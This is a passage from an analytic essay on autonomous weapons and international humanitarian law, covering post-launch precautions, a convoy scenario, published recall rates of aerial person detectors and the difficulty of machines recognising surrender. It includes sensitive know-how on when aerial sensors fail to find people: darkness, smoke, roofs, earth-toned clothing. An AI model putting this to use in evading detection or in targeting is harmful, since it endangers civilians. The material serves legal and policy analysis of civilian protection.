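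This is a good argument about who is responsible, but it does not show that her responsibilities end at deployment. Someone who fires a missile that she can still divert to an empty field has also set a process in motion, yet paragraph 2(b) requires her to divert it if a bus stops beside the target. Wood's summary of Article 57 covers verifying targets, choosing weapons and refraining from launching an attack, but omits the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, which is the part that concerns events after launch.

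When Schmitt and Thurnher wrote, they believed that no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage. They argue that humans can make the judgements the law requires in advance, first when they program the weapon and then when they decide to send it to a particular place. For example, a human could decide that one civilian death is the acceptable maximum for destroying a tank, which they think would generally be reasonable in a high-intensity war. If the weapon calculated a higher number, it would not fire. It would be applying a limit that a human had already set, not replacing the legal judgement. They also expect that users of some future weapons will be able to adjust the limits by radio, for instance after a report of displaced civilians in the area.

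The longer it has been since a human last adjusted the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. Patterns of civilian life may have changed since she studied them before the launch. If she knows that the weapon will be underwater or in an area with heavy jamming, she should assume that launch is her last chance to exercise judgement.

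The disagreement stems from two views of IHL, which Boulanin and colleagues describe. On the first, IHL is only about effects, so armed forces may use any combination of people and machines whose expected and actual effects are lawful. On the second, IHL also requires humans to make certain judgements, so lawful effects are not enough. According to Bruun and colleagues, states seem to agree that people may, within some limit, use autonomous functions to support and carry out parts of these judgements. They do not agree on where the limit lies or how far in advance a user can fulfil her duties. In GGE meetings in 2020, the chair summed up states' views as requiring human judgement to be reasonably close in time to the attack. This excludes a decision made a year earlier but does not settle whether an hour is too long.

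The ICRC makes two replies to the objection. The first is that technical features, such as a sensor that holds fire or a timer that deactivates the weapon, do not by themselves amount to all feasible precautions. Instructions issued before an attack are not enough either, because if they were, there would be no need for a continuing duty to cancel. This reply still allows that such features can be among the precautions taken, and that in some cases nothing more may be feasible.

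The second reply is stronger because it rests on the duty to choose weapons carefully. An attacker cannot choose a weapon that makes a precaution impossible and then use that as an excuse for not taking it. If she could feasibly have used another weapon, autonomous or not, that allowed a human to intervene before the strike, and this would have reduced civilian harm, the law may require her to use that one. The same applies if the autonomous weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene.

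This also explains why the shell is lawful. So little can change during its flight that being able to recall it would seldom prevent harm. Even so, when civilians might turn up, an artillery commander choosing between two equally effective shells should prefer one that can be diverted in flight.

Schmitt and Thurnher disagree with the ICRC on much else but largely agree with it here. They argue that an autonomous weapon is lawful only if no other readily available system could achieve the same thing with less civilian harm. They call this requirement the key to the controversy. They add that an autonomous weapon may cause less civilian harm than the alternatives because it has better sensors or carries non-lethal munitions, and that a ban would then leave civilians worse off.

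A munition with a radio link would let the officer act on the scout's message at 14:35. The enemy may jam the link, but one that works half the time is better than none, unless it gives away her position or makes the munition much less likely to succeed. If she has only unlinked munitions, she could launch four in turn, each limited to 15 minutes, and check the square before each launch. This wouldn't change how many civilian trucks arrive during the hour, but the chance of a new one arriving would be 5% for each munition instead of 18% for a single munition active all hour, and she could hold back the next munition if she found one. She would use more munitions this way, and a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to expect that of her.

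The ICRC's general position is stricter than this case-by-case comparison. It holds that autonomous weapons need to be designed so that users can monitor them, intervene and deactivate them in time. It does not rule out every weapon that users cannot stop, but says that such weapons must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup. These mechanisms do not protect civilians who arrive before they take effect, such as a family that enters the area forty minutes into a one-hour timer.

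### When a civilian vehicle fits the profile

Wood and the ICRC disagree most sharply about weapons that users know may mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. The ICRC regards their use as indiscriminate where users should expect civilian vehicles to trigger them. Wood thinks that using an anti-tank weapon near construction machinery it may also strike can still be lawful, provided destroying the tanks is important enough, no more discriminate weapon is available, and the risk to civilians is not excessive.

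Wood treats the civilian driver's death as incidental harm, which commanders may weigh against military advantage. The ICRC considers it an attack on a civilian object, which no military advantage can justify.

Wood defends the first view with a hypothetical command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians work there, and its importance would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would recognise the soldiers' uniforms, but would also shoot three to five civilians because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone, and must prefer it to the bomb, because the attacker is aiming at the command centre in both cases and the drone kills fewer people.

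The example of the bomb works because the command centre is a fixed military objective and the attacker knows roughly who is inside. But the officer's munition searches 25 square kilometres for six-wheeled trucks, and the family's truck is not inside or beside a military objective when the munition strikes it. Calling the family's deaths incidental does not settle what the attack was directed at.

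An attack must be directed at a "specific military objective". Bruun and colleagues report that some experts think this can be a class of targets, while others think that for autonomous weapons it must be one particular target. Even the broader interpretation doesn't fully resolve the officer's problem, because she wants to attack army trucks but has set the target profile to six-wheeled trucks, which may not all belong to the army.

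The ICRC's approach requires users to ensure that every possible strike is lawful, yet to account only for changes that are reasonably foreseeable. Most people would probably call an 18% chance that a civilian six-wheeler will arrive foreseeable. A 1% chance is less clear, and the ICRC gives no threshold. If the arrival was not reasonably foreseeable and nobody could see it happen, the family may die without anyone having broken the law.

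### A convoy at a canal bridge

Bruun and colleagues recommended that states test their interpretations on concrete scenarios. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (2026), by Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), has since provided such scenarios. It deliberately contains no legal conclusions.

In one scenario, the fictional state Alpha wants to destroy a supply convoy of its enemy, Beta. The convoy includes two armoured vehicles, two military cargo trucks and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One unidentified commercial vehicle carries special munitions or air defence parts. The convoy is driving in the dark through farmland and villages, and it keeps merging with civilian traffic. Alpha plans to attack at a canal bridge, before the convoy disperses into a more populated area. Clouds are expected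 to degrade the sensors within the hour. Alpha's forces may engage only positively identified military objectives.

One option is an autonomous weapon that watches the bridge and strikes vehicles trying to get around it. Persi Paoli and colleagues list civilian vehicles entering the engagement area among its risks. They also describe three versions of the traffic: light, mixed in with the convoy, or fluctuating unpredictably.

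Suppose Alpha's commander activates the weapon at 02:00 with a target profile that covers the armoured vehicles and the cargo trucks. The weapon reaches the bridge and begins to search at 02:10. At 02:25 a civilian freight truck that resembles a military cargo truck turns off the road just before the bridge, and the weapon selects it.

| Reading | When the attack on the truck begins | What follows |
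|---|---|---|
| Activation (ICRC) | 02:00 | The commander should have foreseen such a truck before activating the weapon |
| Start of the search | 02:10 | The commander can use the flight time to check the traffic again, and must if this is feasible |
| Selection of a target | 02:25 | The checks tied to the attack fall due when only the weapon is acting |

If traffic is light and the vehicles are easy to tell apart, the choice of reading makes little difference, because the commander can make a sound assessment at 02:00 that will probably still hold at 02:25. If civilian vehicles are mixed in with the convoy and the cargo trucks look like ordinary freight trucks, the ICRC would regard activation with this profile as indiscriminate. Schmitt and Thurnher would probably reach the same result by asking whether a reasonable attacker would fire when so unsure what the vehicles were. Wood would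 still ask how much the convoy matters and whether a more discriminate option is available.

The readings give different answers when traffic fluctuates unpredictably. At 02:00 the commander knows that a freight truck might come, but not whether one will. On the ICRC's reading, that uncertainty is itself foreseeable, so the cargo trucks have to come out of the target profile, which leaves the two armoured vehicles. Few civilian vehicles resemble those, although a car could still be next to one when the weapon strikes. The truck with the air defence parts was never suitable for the profile, because it looks like any other commercial vehicle.

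If the attack begins only at selection, the commander can keep the cargo trucks in the profile and rely on a check at 02:25. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether the weapon can confirm immediately before the strike that the proportionality assessment is still valid, and whether it can abort or suspend the engagement if it encounters civilians. They also ask what would protect civilians if Alpha lost contact with the weapon. On this reading, the strike's legality may depend on the answers.

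Alpha also has an armoured battalion west of the road that is authorised to engage the convoy. Its gunners could hold fire when a freight truck appeared, though in the dark they might not recognise it either, and the convoy's escorts could shoot back. Schmitt and Thurnher would require the commander to use the battalion if that was expected to cause less civilian harm without making the mission less likely to succeed or putting the soldiers at significant risk. The ICRC would also consider using the battalion, but would not excuse a failure to stop the autonomous weapon on the grounds that it is unable to stop. Alpha could also wait, but that would be a poor option for civilians if the convoy then drove into a town and Alpha attacked it there.

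## Can sensors tell that civilians are present?

If the commander at the canal bridge keeps cargo trucks in the target profile and relies on a check at 02:25, the weapon's sensors have to make that check. They may have to detect a person, which is the easiest task, or tell whether that person is a civilian or a fighter, which is harder. The hardest task is to establish that nobody is there, since an empty house and a house with a family inside can look the same from above.

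Persi Paoli and colleagues quote the ICRC's recommendation that states restrict autonomous weapons to situations where civilians and civilian objects "are not present". Following it depends on the hardest task, which is knowing that they are absent. That knowledge can come only from earlier reconnaissance, a barrier that keeps people out, or sensors.

### What cameras and radar register

A daylight camera records visible light reflected from the scene. It needs light and a person who stands out from the background, so it can miss someone in brown clothes on brown soil. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm objects give off. It works at night, but it can pick out a person only if their body is warmer or cooler than its surroundings, and on a hot afternoon the ground can be as warm as skin. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes. It works in darkness and through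 smoke, and it is good at detecting movement because a moving object shifts the frequency of the echo. Someone standing still returns a faint echo that is easily lost among echoes from the ground. Radar also gives too little detail to show what a person is wearing.

Smoke scatters visible light and, when thick or hot, also blocks the view of thermal cameras. Leaves block both visible-light and thermal cameras except where there are gaps. Roofs and car bodies block both completely, so a thermal camera above a house measures only the temperature of the roof. Ordinary window glass stops most of the infrared that thermal cameras use, so they cannot detect people in a car through the windscreen. Some long-wavelength radars can penetrate foliage and walls, but they provide less detail and cannot penetrate metal.

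When the munition flew over the displaced family at 14:50, a thermal camera would have shown the warm engine, the roof of the cab and whatever covered the household goods, but not the people underneath.

People are harder to detect from farther away because each person takes up fewer pixels. Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* by flying drones over 28 volunteers on a mountain in Croatia. They sorted the images by how much ground one pixel covered. Their software found at least 95% of the people when a pixel covered no more than 2.5 centimetres, and 14% when it covered 6 to 6.5 centimetres. Shoulders 45 centimetres wide span at least 18 pixels in the sharper images and about seven in the coarser ones.

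### How many people do detectors find from the air?

Armed forces publish little about how well their weapons' sensors find civilians. The best open evidence comes from search and rescue, where researchers test whether software can find lost or injured people in drone images. Their main measure is recall, the share of the people present that the software finds. A detector with 80% recall has a missed-detection rate of 20%.

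*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors of different designs on two public image collections. HERIDAL shows wilderness from high altitude, and SARD shows actors playing injured or lost people from a lower altitude. In clear daylight, the detectors found 75% to 79% of the people in HERIDAL and 88% to 89% in SARD.

A weapon will often fly over places that were not in its software's training data. To test this case, Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, kept whole locations out of the training data and ran a standard small detector on them. It found 45% of the people in HERIDAL, with almost one false alarm per image. The drop from 75% or more has at least two causes: the places were new, and Venkat and Anjali shrank each image to a fifth of its width, whereas Vinaykumar and Kamasani kept the detail by cutting the images into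 tiles. When a second model on the ground rechecked the 16 most likely spots in each image, the share of people found rose to 54%. On HIT-UAV, a collection of thermal images taken from high altitude, the small detector found 54.5% of the people in recordings it had not trained on, with one false alarm in about seven images.

| Test | View | Recall | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARD, clear daylight (Vinaykumar and Kamasani) | Colour, lower altitude | 88–89% | 11–12% |
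| HERIDAL, clear daylight (Vinaykumar and Kamasani) | Colour, high altitude | 75–79% | 21–25% |
| HERIDAL, new locations (Venkat and Anjali) | Colour, high altitude | 45% | 55% |
| HIT-UAV, new recordings (Venkat and Anjali) | Thermal, high altitude | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| Croatia, first experiment (Dumenčić and colleagues) | Colour, 2–2.5 cm per pixel | 95% | 5% |
| Croatia, second experiment, two missions (Dumenčić and colleagues) | Colour, 2–2.5 cm per pixel, aiming for 55–75 m | 37% and 68% | 63% and 32% |

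These figures are for detecting one person in one image. A group is easier to notice, because finding one member is enough to show that civilians are present. If a detector finds each person 30% of the time and its misses are independent, it finds at least one member of a family of four 76% of the time. Being in a group does not help if all four are in the same car, because the misses are then not independent.

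### People who are partly hidden

Most test images show people in the open. To add images of partly hidden people, Russell Bernal, Scheirer and Cleland-Huang (2023), in *NOMAD*, used a drone to film 100 actors as they walked, lay down and hid behind obstacles, at five distances from 10 to 90 metres. For each of 42,825 frames, annotators added up the visible body parts and gave the person one of ten visibility grades, from "up to 10%" to "up to 100%".

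Three standard detectors, trained mostly on pictures taken at ground level, did much worse as the actors got further away or hid more of their bodies. The training pictures may have explained this, so for *Psych-Occlusion* (Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer, 2024) the same team trained a detector on 80 of the actors and tested it on others. Its performance was still "too poor" to be useful when less than half the body was visible and the drone was more than 10 metres away.

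The researchers also showed about 5,000 of the images to online workers, told them that every picture contained a person, and asked them to find that person. The workers, too, did worse when the person was farther away or more hidden. At 30 metres they needed about 18 seconds per picture, while software can process one in under a tenth of a second.

NOMAD does not provide a missed-detection rate. Russell Bernal and colleagues instead report average precision, a score that combines missed people and false alarms across all alarm thresholds. Every graded frame also shows at least part of the actor, so the graded data don't include the hardest case for a weapon, a person under a roof.

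Forests are a partial exception to the difficulty of detecting hidden people. Venkat and Anjali describe an earlier experiment in which a drone combined thermal images from many points along its path. Each image showed the ground through different gaps between the leaves, and combining them blurred the leaves out. The method found 38 of 42 people hidden under trees, with one false alert. The drone flew at about 35 metres and one metre per second, and the people had to keep still and be warmer than the forest floor.

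It covered about six hectares in eight flights. At that rate, covering the officer's 25 square kilometres would take more than 3,000 flights, though a single effect area with a radius of 50 metres would take about one.

Colour cameras can do something similar, but less well. *Under-Canopy Terrain Reconstruction in Dense Forests* (2026) compares thermal and colour methods on the same forest scenes. The thermal method found 52 people with two false alarms, and the colour method found 34 with 18. Both counts exclude anyone who was not at least partly visible in the combined image.

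### New places, bad weather and dull clothes

Published scores can be too high because the test images resemble the training images too closely. A drone takes many nearly identical frames within seconds, and these can end up in both the training and test sets. In the copy of the HERIDAL dataset that Venkat and Anjali used, 66 of the 103 official test images were exact duplicates of training images. On the HIT-UAV dataset, their own very small detector found 33% of the people under the official division of the images, but 12% when they kept each recording entirely in one set. They call this comparison exploratory because overlap may not explain all of the difference.

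Detectors also perform worse on images taken from the air. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of a decade of research, reports that two well-known detectors lost 30% and 50% of their performance on aerial images compared with images taken from the ground.

Dumenčić and colleagues repeated their experiment on the same mountain three and a half months later, with 78 volunteers, additional cameras and fog. At the level of detail where the software had previously found 95% of the people, it now found 68% on one mission and 37% on another. They attribute the drop mainly to the greater variety of people, cameras and backgrounds. Users of a weapon specified from the first result would have expected it to miss one person in twenty, but in the second experiment the software missed about a third of the people on one mission and nearly two thirds on the other.

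The number of false alarms also changes from one location to another. Venkat and Anjali set their standard detector's alarm threshold at one location and left it unchanged, as a force in the field might. At new locations, the detector produced between 1.7 and 3.4 times as many false alarms as they intended.

They also tested clothing and movement with their own footage. A person in red walking over bright gravel, 117 metres below the drone, was among the detector's 16 most likely spots in up to 92% of frames. A person in earth tones was among them in at most 7.5% of frames, whether lying in the open at 117 metres, sitting by a tree at 90 or half under the canopy at 60. A bright vest raised this to up to 100% at 90 metres. The footage comes from one site on two afternoons, and clothing, pose and height varied together, so it does not show which matters most. Still, civilians sheltering from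 a war are more likely to resemble the person by the tree than the one in red.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani altered clear images to imitate smoke, dust, rain and darkness, and kept each detector's alarm threshold fixed. In the heaviest smoke, recall fell to between 15% and 41%, depending on the detector and the image collection. In the heaviest dust, it fell to between 5% and 16%. With about a twentieth of the original light, which they compare to dim dusk, none of the three detectors found anyone in either collection.

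Simulated dusk might make the detectors look worse than they are, so one was also tested on 300 real night photographs taken by drones. It found 2 of 759 people. Darkness may not be the only reason for this poor result, because the photographs were of cities, unlike the training images. Extra training on darkened images raised the share of people found in simulated dusk to at most 19%, but the retrained detector found only 4 of the 759 people in the real photographs. A thermal camera would be the obvious remedy at night.

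Detectors have also performed poorly in a real search. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (2023), by Thomas Manzini and Robin Murphy, describes the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker who disappeared in Japan in April 2023. Their detector had found 84% of the people in the HERIDAL dataset, but on images from the search it labelled rocks and tree limbs as people and missed members of the search team who were in the pictures. A companion paper, *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023), reports that three methods applied to nearly 99 gigabytes of drone imagery singled out only four images with possible signs of a person. The searchers never found Wu-Murad. She may not have been in any of the images, so the methods did not necessarily miss her.

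### Civilian or fighter?

At 14:15 in the truck case, a woman and two children stood ten metres from an army truck with soldiers around it. A weapon that held fire whenever it detected a person would have spared them, but it would also hardly ever strike a truck with its crew nearby. A weapon that attacks crewed targets and still protects bystanders has to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

Errors in classifying individuals add up across a group. Suppose a classifier mistakes one soldier in ten for a civilian, independently each time. With ten soldiers around a truck and no civilians, it will report at least one civilian 65% of the time. If an army adjusted the classifier to report fewer civilians, it would mistake more real civilians for soldiers.

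Few open tests of this task exist. *A Multi-Class UAV Military Object Detection Dataset* (Shatnawi, 2026) reports an average precision of 89.6% for a detector that sorts objects in aerial images into tanks, drones, soldiers and other people. Shatnawi had too few real drone pictures of soldiers, so he or she generated them in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The civilians came from photographs chosen because they looked distinct from the soldiers. A detector could therefore do well on this test partly by telling game images from photographs. The score doesn't show how well it would distinguish fighters from civilians in a village where fighters wear jeans and a farmer wears an old army jacket.

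A sensor that recognised clothes and rifles perfectly could still fail to identify civilians, because civilian status depends on a person's role and conduct, which an image may not show. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to assess conduct more directly with a programme called Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), which was to use drones and other sensors to find hostile people in cities before American troops came into contact with them. GCN (2018) reported that the system would also measure how people respond to "natural or created stimuli" and use their behaviour to infer intent. For instance, a loudspeaker message asking people to keep away from a road might separate those who turn back from those who keep coming.

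But someone who keeps coming could be a civilian who is deaf or looking for a child, and a trained fighter could turn back and try another street. A munition that passes over in seconds would also have little time to run such a test.

Williams (2019), in *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?*, names four companies that worked on the first phase of DARPA's URSA programme, and Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019) says the programme included ethics advisers from the outset. DARPA's own page, *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy*, says that humans would make the final decision about any response, but it gives no test results. URSA therefore shows that the agency thought the problem worth funding, but not that anyone solved it. The Sociable, in connection with another project on behaviour in cities, quotes DARPA as calling human inference,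 despite its biases and imperfect memory, "our most reliable method" for judging who may be a threat.

### What a "clear" report is worth

If a weapon's sensors detect no civilians in the effect area, the chance that civilians are there anyway depends on the sensors' accuracy and on how likely their presence was before the check.

Suppose civilians are present in 100 of 1,000 places, a 10% chance that is slightly higher than for a strike in the village discussed earlier. The sensor raises a false alarm in 10% of the 900 empty places, so it reports the other 810 as clear. If it detects civilians 80% of the time, it also reports 20 of the occupied places as clear. Of its 830 "clear" reports, 20, or 2.4%, are therefore wrong.

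If the sensor detects civilians only 30% of the time, it misses them in 70 of the 100 places where they are present. Then 70 of its 880 "clear" reports are wrong, so a place reported clear still has an 8% chance of containing civilians, only slightly lower than the 10% chance before the check.

In general, if p is the chance of civilians before the check, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

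P(civilians present, given "clear") = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

| Chance of civilians before the check | After "clear", 80% detection | After "clear", 30% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 8% |
| 50% | 18% | 44% |

The bottom row is for a place like a busy market road. Even when a good sensor detects no civilians there, the chance that some are present is still almost one in five, because their presence was so likely beforehand.

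The false-alarm rate hardly affects these numbers. Cutting it from 10% to 1% lowers the 2.4% to 2.2%. It strongly affects how often the weapon holds fire when no civilians are present, which matters when its designers set the alarm threshold. The rate of missed detections is more useful to a commander deciding whether to trust a "clear" reading.

Venkat and Anjali's thermal test is a more realistic example. The detector found 54.5% of people and raised 0.14 false alarms per image. If those alarms are spread randomly across images, about 13% of empty images contain at least one. If there is a 10% chance that a single person is present, a "clear" report lowers it to 5.5%. For a motionless person in earth tones, whose detection rate is perhaps 7.5%, the chance stays at about 10% after a "clear" report.

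The commander will seldom know which of these detection rates applies. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that when conditions worsened, the detectors mostly stopped finding people, while the boxes they still drew were accurate. The software therefore draws no boxes both when a field is empty and when it can no longer detect the people there. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest measuring the light on board the aircraft, which is easy to do, so that the system can at least indicate when it is too dark to search. A weapon could similarly treat the spaces under roofs and inside closed vehicles as unsearched, so that "clear" would mean that it found nobody in the places where it could have found someone.

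### Looking again through the same roof

A loitering munition can pass over a place several times. Ten looks are much better than one, provided that each has an independent chance of detecting someone. With 30% detection, the chance of missing someone ten times in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If false alarms come from the same rocks and bushes every time, so that extra looks do not add any, ten "clear" reports would reduce the risk that someone is present from 10% to about 0.3%.

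Now suppose the sensor detects civilians 30% of the time for a different reason. Half of them are indoors, where it never finds them, and half are outdoors, where it finds them 60% of the time. The result after one look is the same 8%, but further looks help much less:

| "Clear" reports | Each look has a fresh 30% chance | Half the civilians are under a roof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 6.7% |
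| 10 | 0.3% | 5.8% |

Further looks cannot bring the risk below 5.8%, because half of the civilians remain as invisible as before. If everyone the sensor misses is indoors, the risk stays at 8% however often it looks. Multiplying the misses together as if they were independent would give a risk of 0.3%, when the true figure is at least 5.8%.

A different view can reveal people a sensor has missed. The thermal drone in the forest succeeded because each new position let it see through new gaps, but a roof has no gaps. A lower angle might show people through a doorway. Russell Bernal and colleagues point out that someone is often in view for several seconds of a flight, during which more of the body may become visible. Watching a house from before dawn and counting who goes in could also help, but a weapon that arrives at noon doesn't have that evidence.

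### Software that warns the operator

Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA approached the problem from the other side. They started from the ways in which armed forces have killed civilians and asked where AI could help. Their 2022 report proposes four kinds of alert as starting points:

- People who come near the target while the operators are concentrating on the target itself.
- Differences between the images that planners used to estimate civilian harm and newer ones, such as extra cars beside a building.
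- A mix-up in tracking, where the vehicle that the operators are following is no longer the one they began with.
- Protected symbols such as the red cross and red crescent, which operators may have overlooked.

The first alert addresses what went wrong in the Kabul strike, where the team was focused on a white Toyota and nobody noticed the child on the video. Software can look for people in every frame. CNA examined the strike and concluded that such tools could possibly have helped to avert the harm. They would not detect people whom no camera could see, such as the four in the parked cars at the checkpoint in Iraq.

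The report's summary mentions field experiments, carried out by the Australian armed forces, for only one of the four ideas, the one about protected symbols. A large red cross on a white roof is much easier for a sensor to detect than a person is, because it is meant to be seen from the air. But the symbol does not prove that a building is legally protected, since a hospital can lose its protection and a dishonest party can paint a cross on an ammunition store.

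CNA's proposals also depend on an operator receiving the alert. So do the tools described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, which give a targeting officer better information but leave the decision to the officer. An autonomous weapon without a communications link can't alert an operator, so its detector can help only if it can make the weapon hold fire.

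Lewis and Ilachinski write that they do not see armed forces trying to field capabilities because they would reduce civilian harm. Precision-guided bombs may spare civilians, but militaries bought them to hit targets more effectively.

### What armed forces may know already

Armed forces and arms manufacturers presumably test their own detectors on their own images, but they rarely publish the results. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), from research institutes and defence companies in several European countries, did publish some test results in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. They tested publicly available detectors on STORE, a military image collection that only the project's partners can use. It includes people, civilian cars, tanks and other armoured vehicles, in snow, rain and partial cover.

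For objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels in aerial images, none of the detectors tested reached an average precision of 10%, even after extra training on civilian drone images. Average precision is a stricter measure than recall, and it also falls when the box drawn around an object fits loosely. The researchers note that detectors lost points for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box. A score below 10% therefore does not mean that the software missed nine people in ten. They conclude that good performance still requires training on military images.

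A military that has such images may well do much better than the published results. It can also afford larger lenses, combine thermal cameras with radar, and use bigger models than the small detector that Venkat and Anjali tested. They chose that detector because it might fit on a cheap onboard computer. None of these tests used the large general-purpose AI models that can describe a picture in words, and Liezenga and colleagues call the use of such models an underexplored direction.

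In other respects, detecting people is harder on a battlefield than in a rescue exercise. People in a war hide from drones, whereas a lost hiker wants to be found. Buildings burn, and a munition may have to fly faster and higher than a search drone to survive. A weapon's sensors could therefore perform better or worse than the publicly available figures. Better sensors and larger models would probably raise recall for people in the open, but they would do little to help detect a family under a metal roof.

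A state that claims its weapon can check for civilians could make the claim testable, without revealing how the sensor works, by publishing the system's recall (the share of people present that it detects) in different conditions. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend that developers of rescue systems publish recall separately for night, smoke, dust and rain, at the one alarm threshold the system will use in the field. For a weapon, the state would also need to publish recall for people indoors and in vehicles.

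## Can a weapon recognise surrender, injury or a return to civilian use?

Even a sensor that detected every person in the effect area could not determine whether they were still lawful targets. To spare a soldier who has just surrendered, or a truck that has returned to civilian use, a weapon would have to detect a change in legal status, which sometimes has no outward sign.

### Out of the fight under Article 41

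Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat. A person has this status if he is in the enemy's power, if he clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or if wounds or sickness have left him unconscious or otherwise unable to defend himself. He loses it if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

A person can gain or lose this protection within seconds. A rifleman who drops his weapon and raises his hands is protected from that moment, but he becomes a target again if he picks the rifle back up.

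Article 41 protects people whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as hors de combat. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* (Umbrello and Wood, 2021) points out that an attacker's failure to notice therefore does not end the protection. Criminal liability is narrower, because the protocol makes such an attack a war crime only if the attacker knows the person's status. A commander whose munition kills a surrendering soldier out of everyone's sight may have broken Article 41 without committing a war crime.

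Whether a wounded fighter may be attacked depends on whether he can still defend himself. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains that a badly injured fighter who keeps shooting remains a target. Umbrello and Wood note that soldiers may attack an enemy asleep in his barracks, but not one knocked unconscious in the fighting. To a thermal camera overhead, the sleeping soldier, the unconscious one and a sniper waiting for a shot all look like warm, motionless shapes.

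### What surrender communicates

Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, accepts that a weapon may be able to tell a tank from a car, but argues that recognising surrender is much harder. Part of the difficulty is perception. Sparrow suggests that software might find enemy soldiers by looking for a warm body within half a metre of a radar echo typical of a firearm. That rule would still match a man who had just laid his rifle at his feet, so to recognise surrender the software must also register what the soldier is doing.

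The other difficulty is that surrender is a message whose meaning depends on context. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, breaks it down into several intentions. The soldier intends to stop fighting and place himself under enemy control, and he intends the enemy to realise this. He also intends to make it so plain that anyone who missed it would be negligent or unreasonable. Surrender resembles a promise in that, under the right conditions, giving the signal is the act itself.

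States disagree about what a white flag means. The ICRC, citing a 2018 article by the legal scholar Russell Buchan, lists Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic among those that treat it as surrender, and Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States among those that treat it as a request to negotiate or communicate. According to the British military manual, the flag legally signals only such a request, but in practice it has come to indicate surrender when individual soldiers or small groups show it during a fight. Software that recognised every white flag would still have to determine who was showing it and in what situation.

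People also misjudge surrender. At Goose Green, during the Falklands War of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag. A British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they took for a surrender, and enemy fire killed them. The incident is disputed, but apparently one group of Argentines wanted to surrender and another did not.

Movements can also be ambiguous. The ICRC gives the example of one soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands, and another who is about to shoulder his weapon and attack. In both cases the soldier bends, his rifle moves and his arms come up. Knowing what happened just before, for instance that the soldier's unit has been shouting for a ceasefire, may help a human observer.

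Perfidy, which includes pretending to surrender to gain an advantage, is another problem. Sparrow argues that if a weapon spared everyone who raised their hands, soldiers could raise theirs whenever it came over and resume fighting when it left. A weapon that ignored the gesture after one false surrender would need to determine with great certainty that the same people were pretending again. An autonomous weapon also probably couldn't take prisoners. Soldiers who surrendered in good faith, with no enemy troops around to collect them, would be entitled to rejoin the war after a reasonable time, and this might look much like perfidy to the other side.

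### The reply that no mind-reading is needed

Wood thinks critics overstate the difficulty of recognising surrender. Article 41 protects a soldier who *clearly expresses* an intention to surrender, so he must make that intention clear, and his enemies need not guess at it. The recognised gestures also tend to remove his ability to fight. A man who shouts that he surrenders while still firing has no protection. On this view, machines can learn to recognise surrender from visible patterns such as empty, raised hands.

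This argument answers the claim that a machine would need to read minds. It works best when a lone soldier walks into the open in daylight with his hands up. But a sensor can fail to identify a gesture that is clear to a person who understands the situation, and the test under Article 41 is what the attacker should have recognised. If an ordinary infantryman in the same place would have seen a surrender, the low resolution of the weapon's camera is a weak defence.

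Wood argues that, under the Rendulic Rule, the law holds an infantryman clearing a trench to a higher standard than the pilot of a fast jet, who can learn much less about the people below. The standard for an autonomous weapon would depend on its sensors and its distance from the fighting. That seems fair for a single strike from high altitude, but it is less convincing for a ground robot five metres from a wounded man, because the robot's designers and users chose its poor sensors.

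### Has anyone tested it?

Wood writes that machines can reliably recognise patterns such as laying down arms and raising hands, and that some existing weapons do so. The example is a group of South Korean sentry systems that, according to press and policy articles from 2015, can call on people to surrender and recognise several signs that they are doing so. Wood writes that these systems "are claimed" to have this ability, and the claim comes with no error rate.

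No published experiment appears to have measured how often a machine recognises surrender or can tell that a wounded person can no longer fight. The search-and-rescue images of actors playing injured people are relevant, but the software only had to find the actors, not judge whether they could defend themselves.

A useful test would include people who surrender in different ways, fighters who make similar movements, and fighters who fake surrender. It would have to report how often the weapon misses a real surrender and how often it mistakes other behaviour for surrender. Suppose a weapon encounters 1,000 enemy soldiers, 20 of whom are surrendering. It recognises 90% of the surrenders and mistakes 5% of the other soldiers for people surrendering. It then attacks two soldiers who are surrendering and spares 67, of whom 18 are surrendering and 49 are not. Nearly three-quarters of those it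 spares are still fighting, so a commander might well ask the engineers to make the weapon require stronger evidence of surrender before holding fire.

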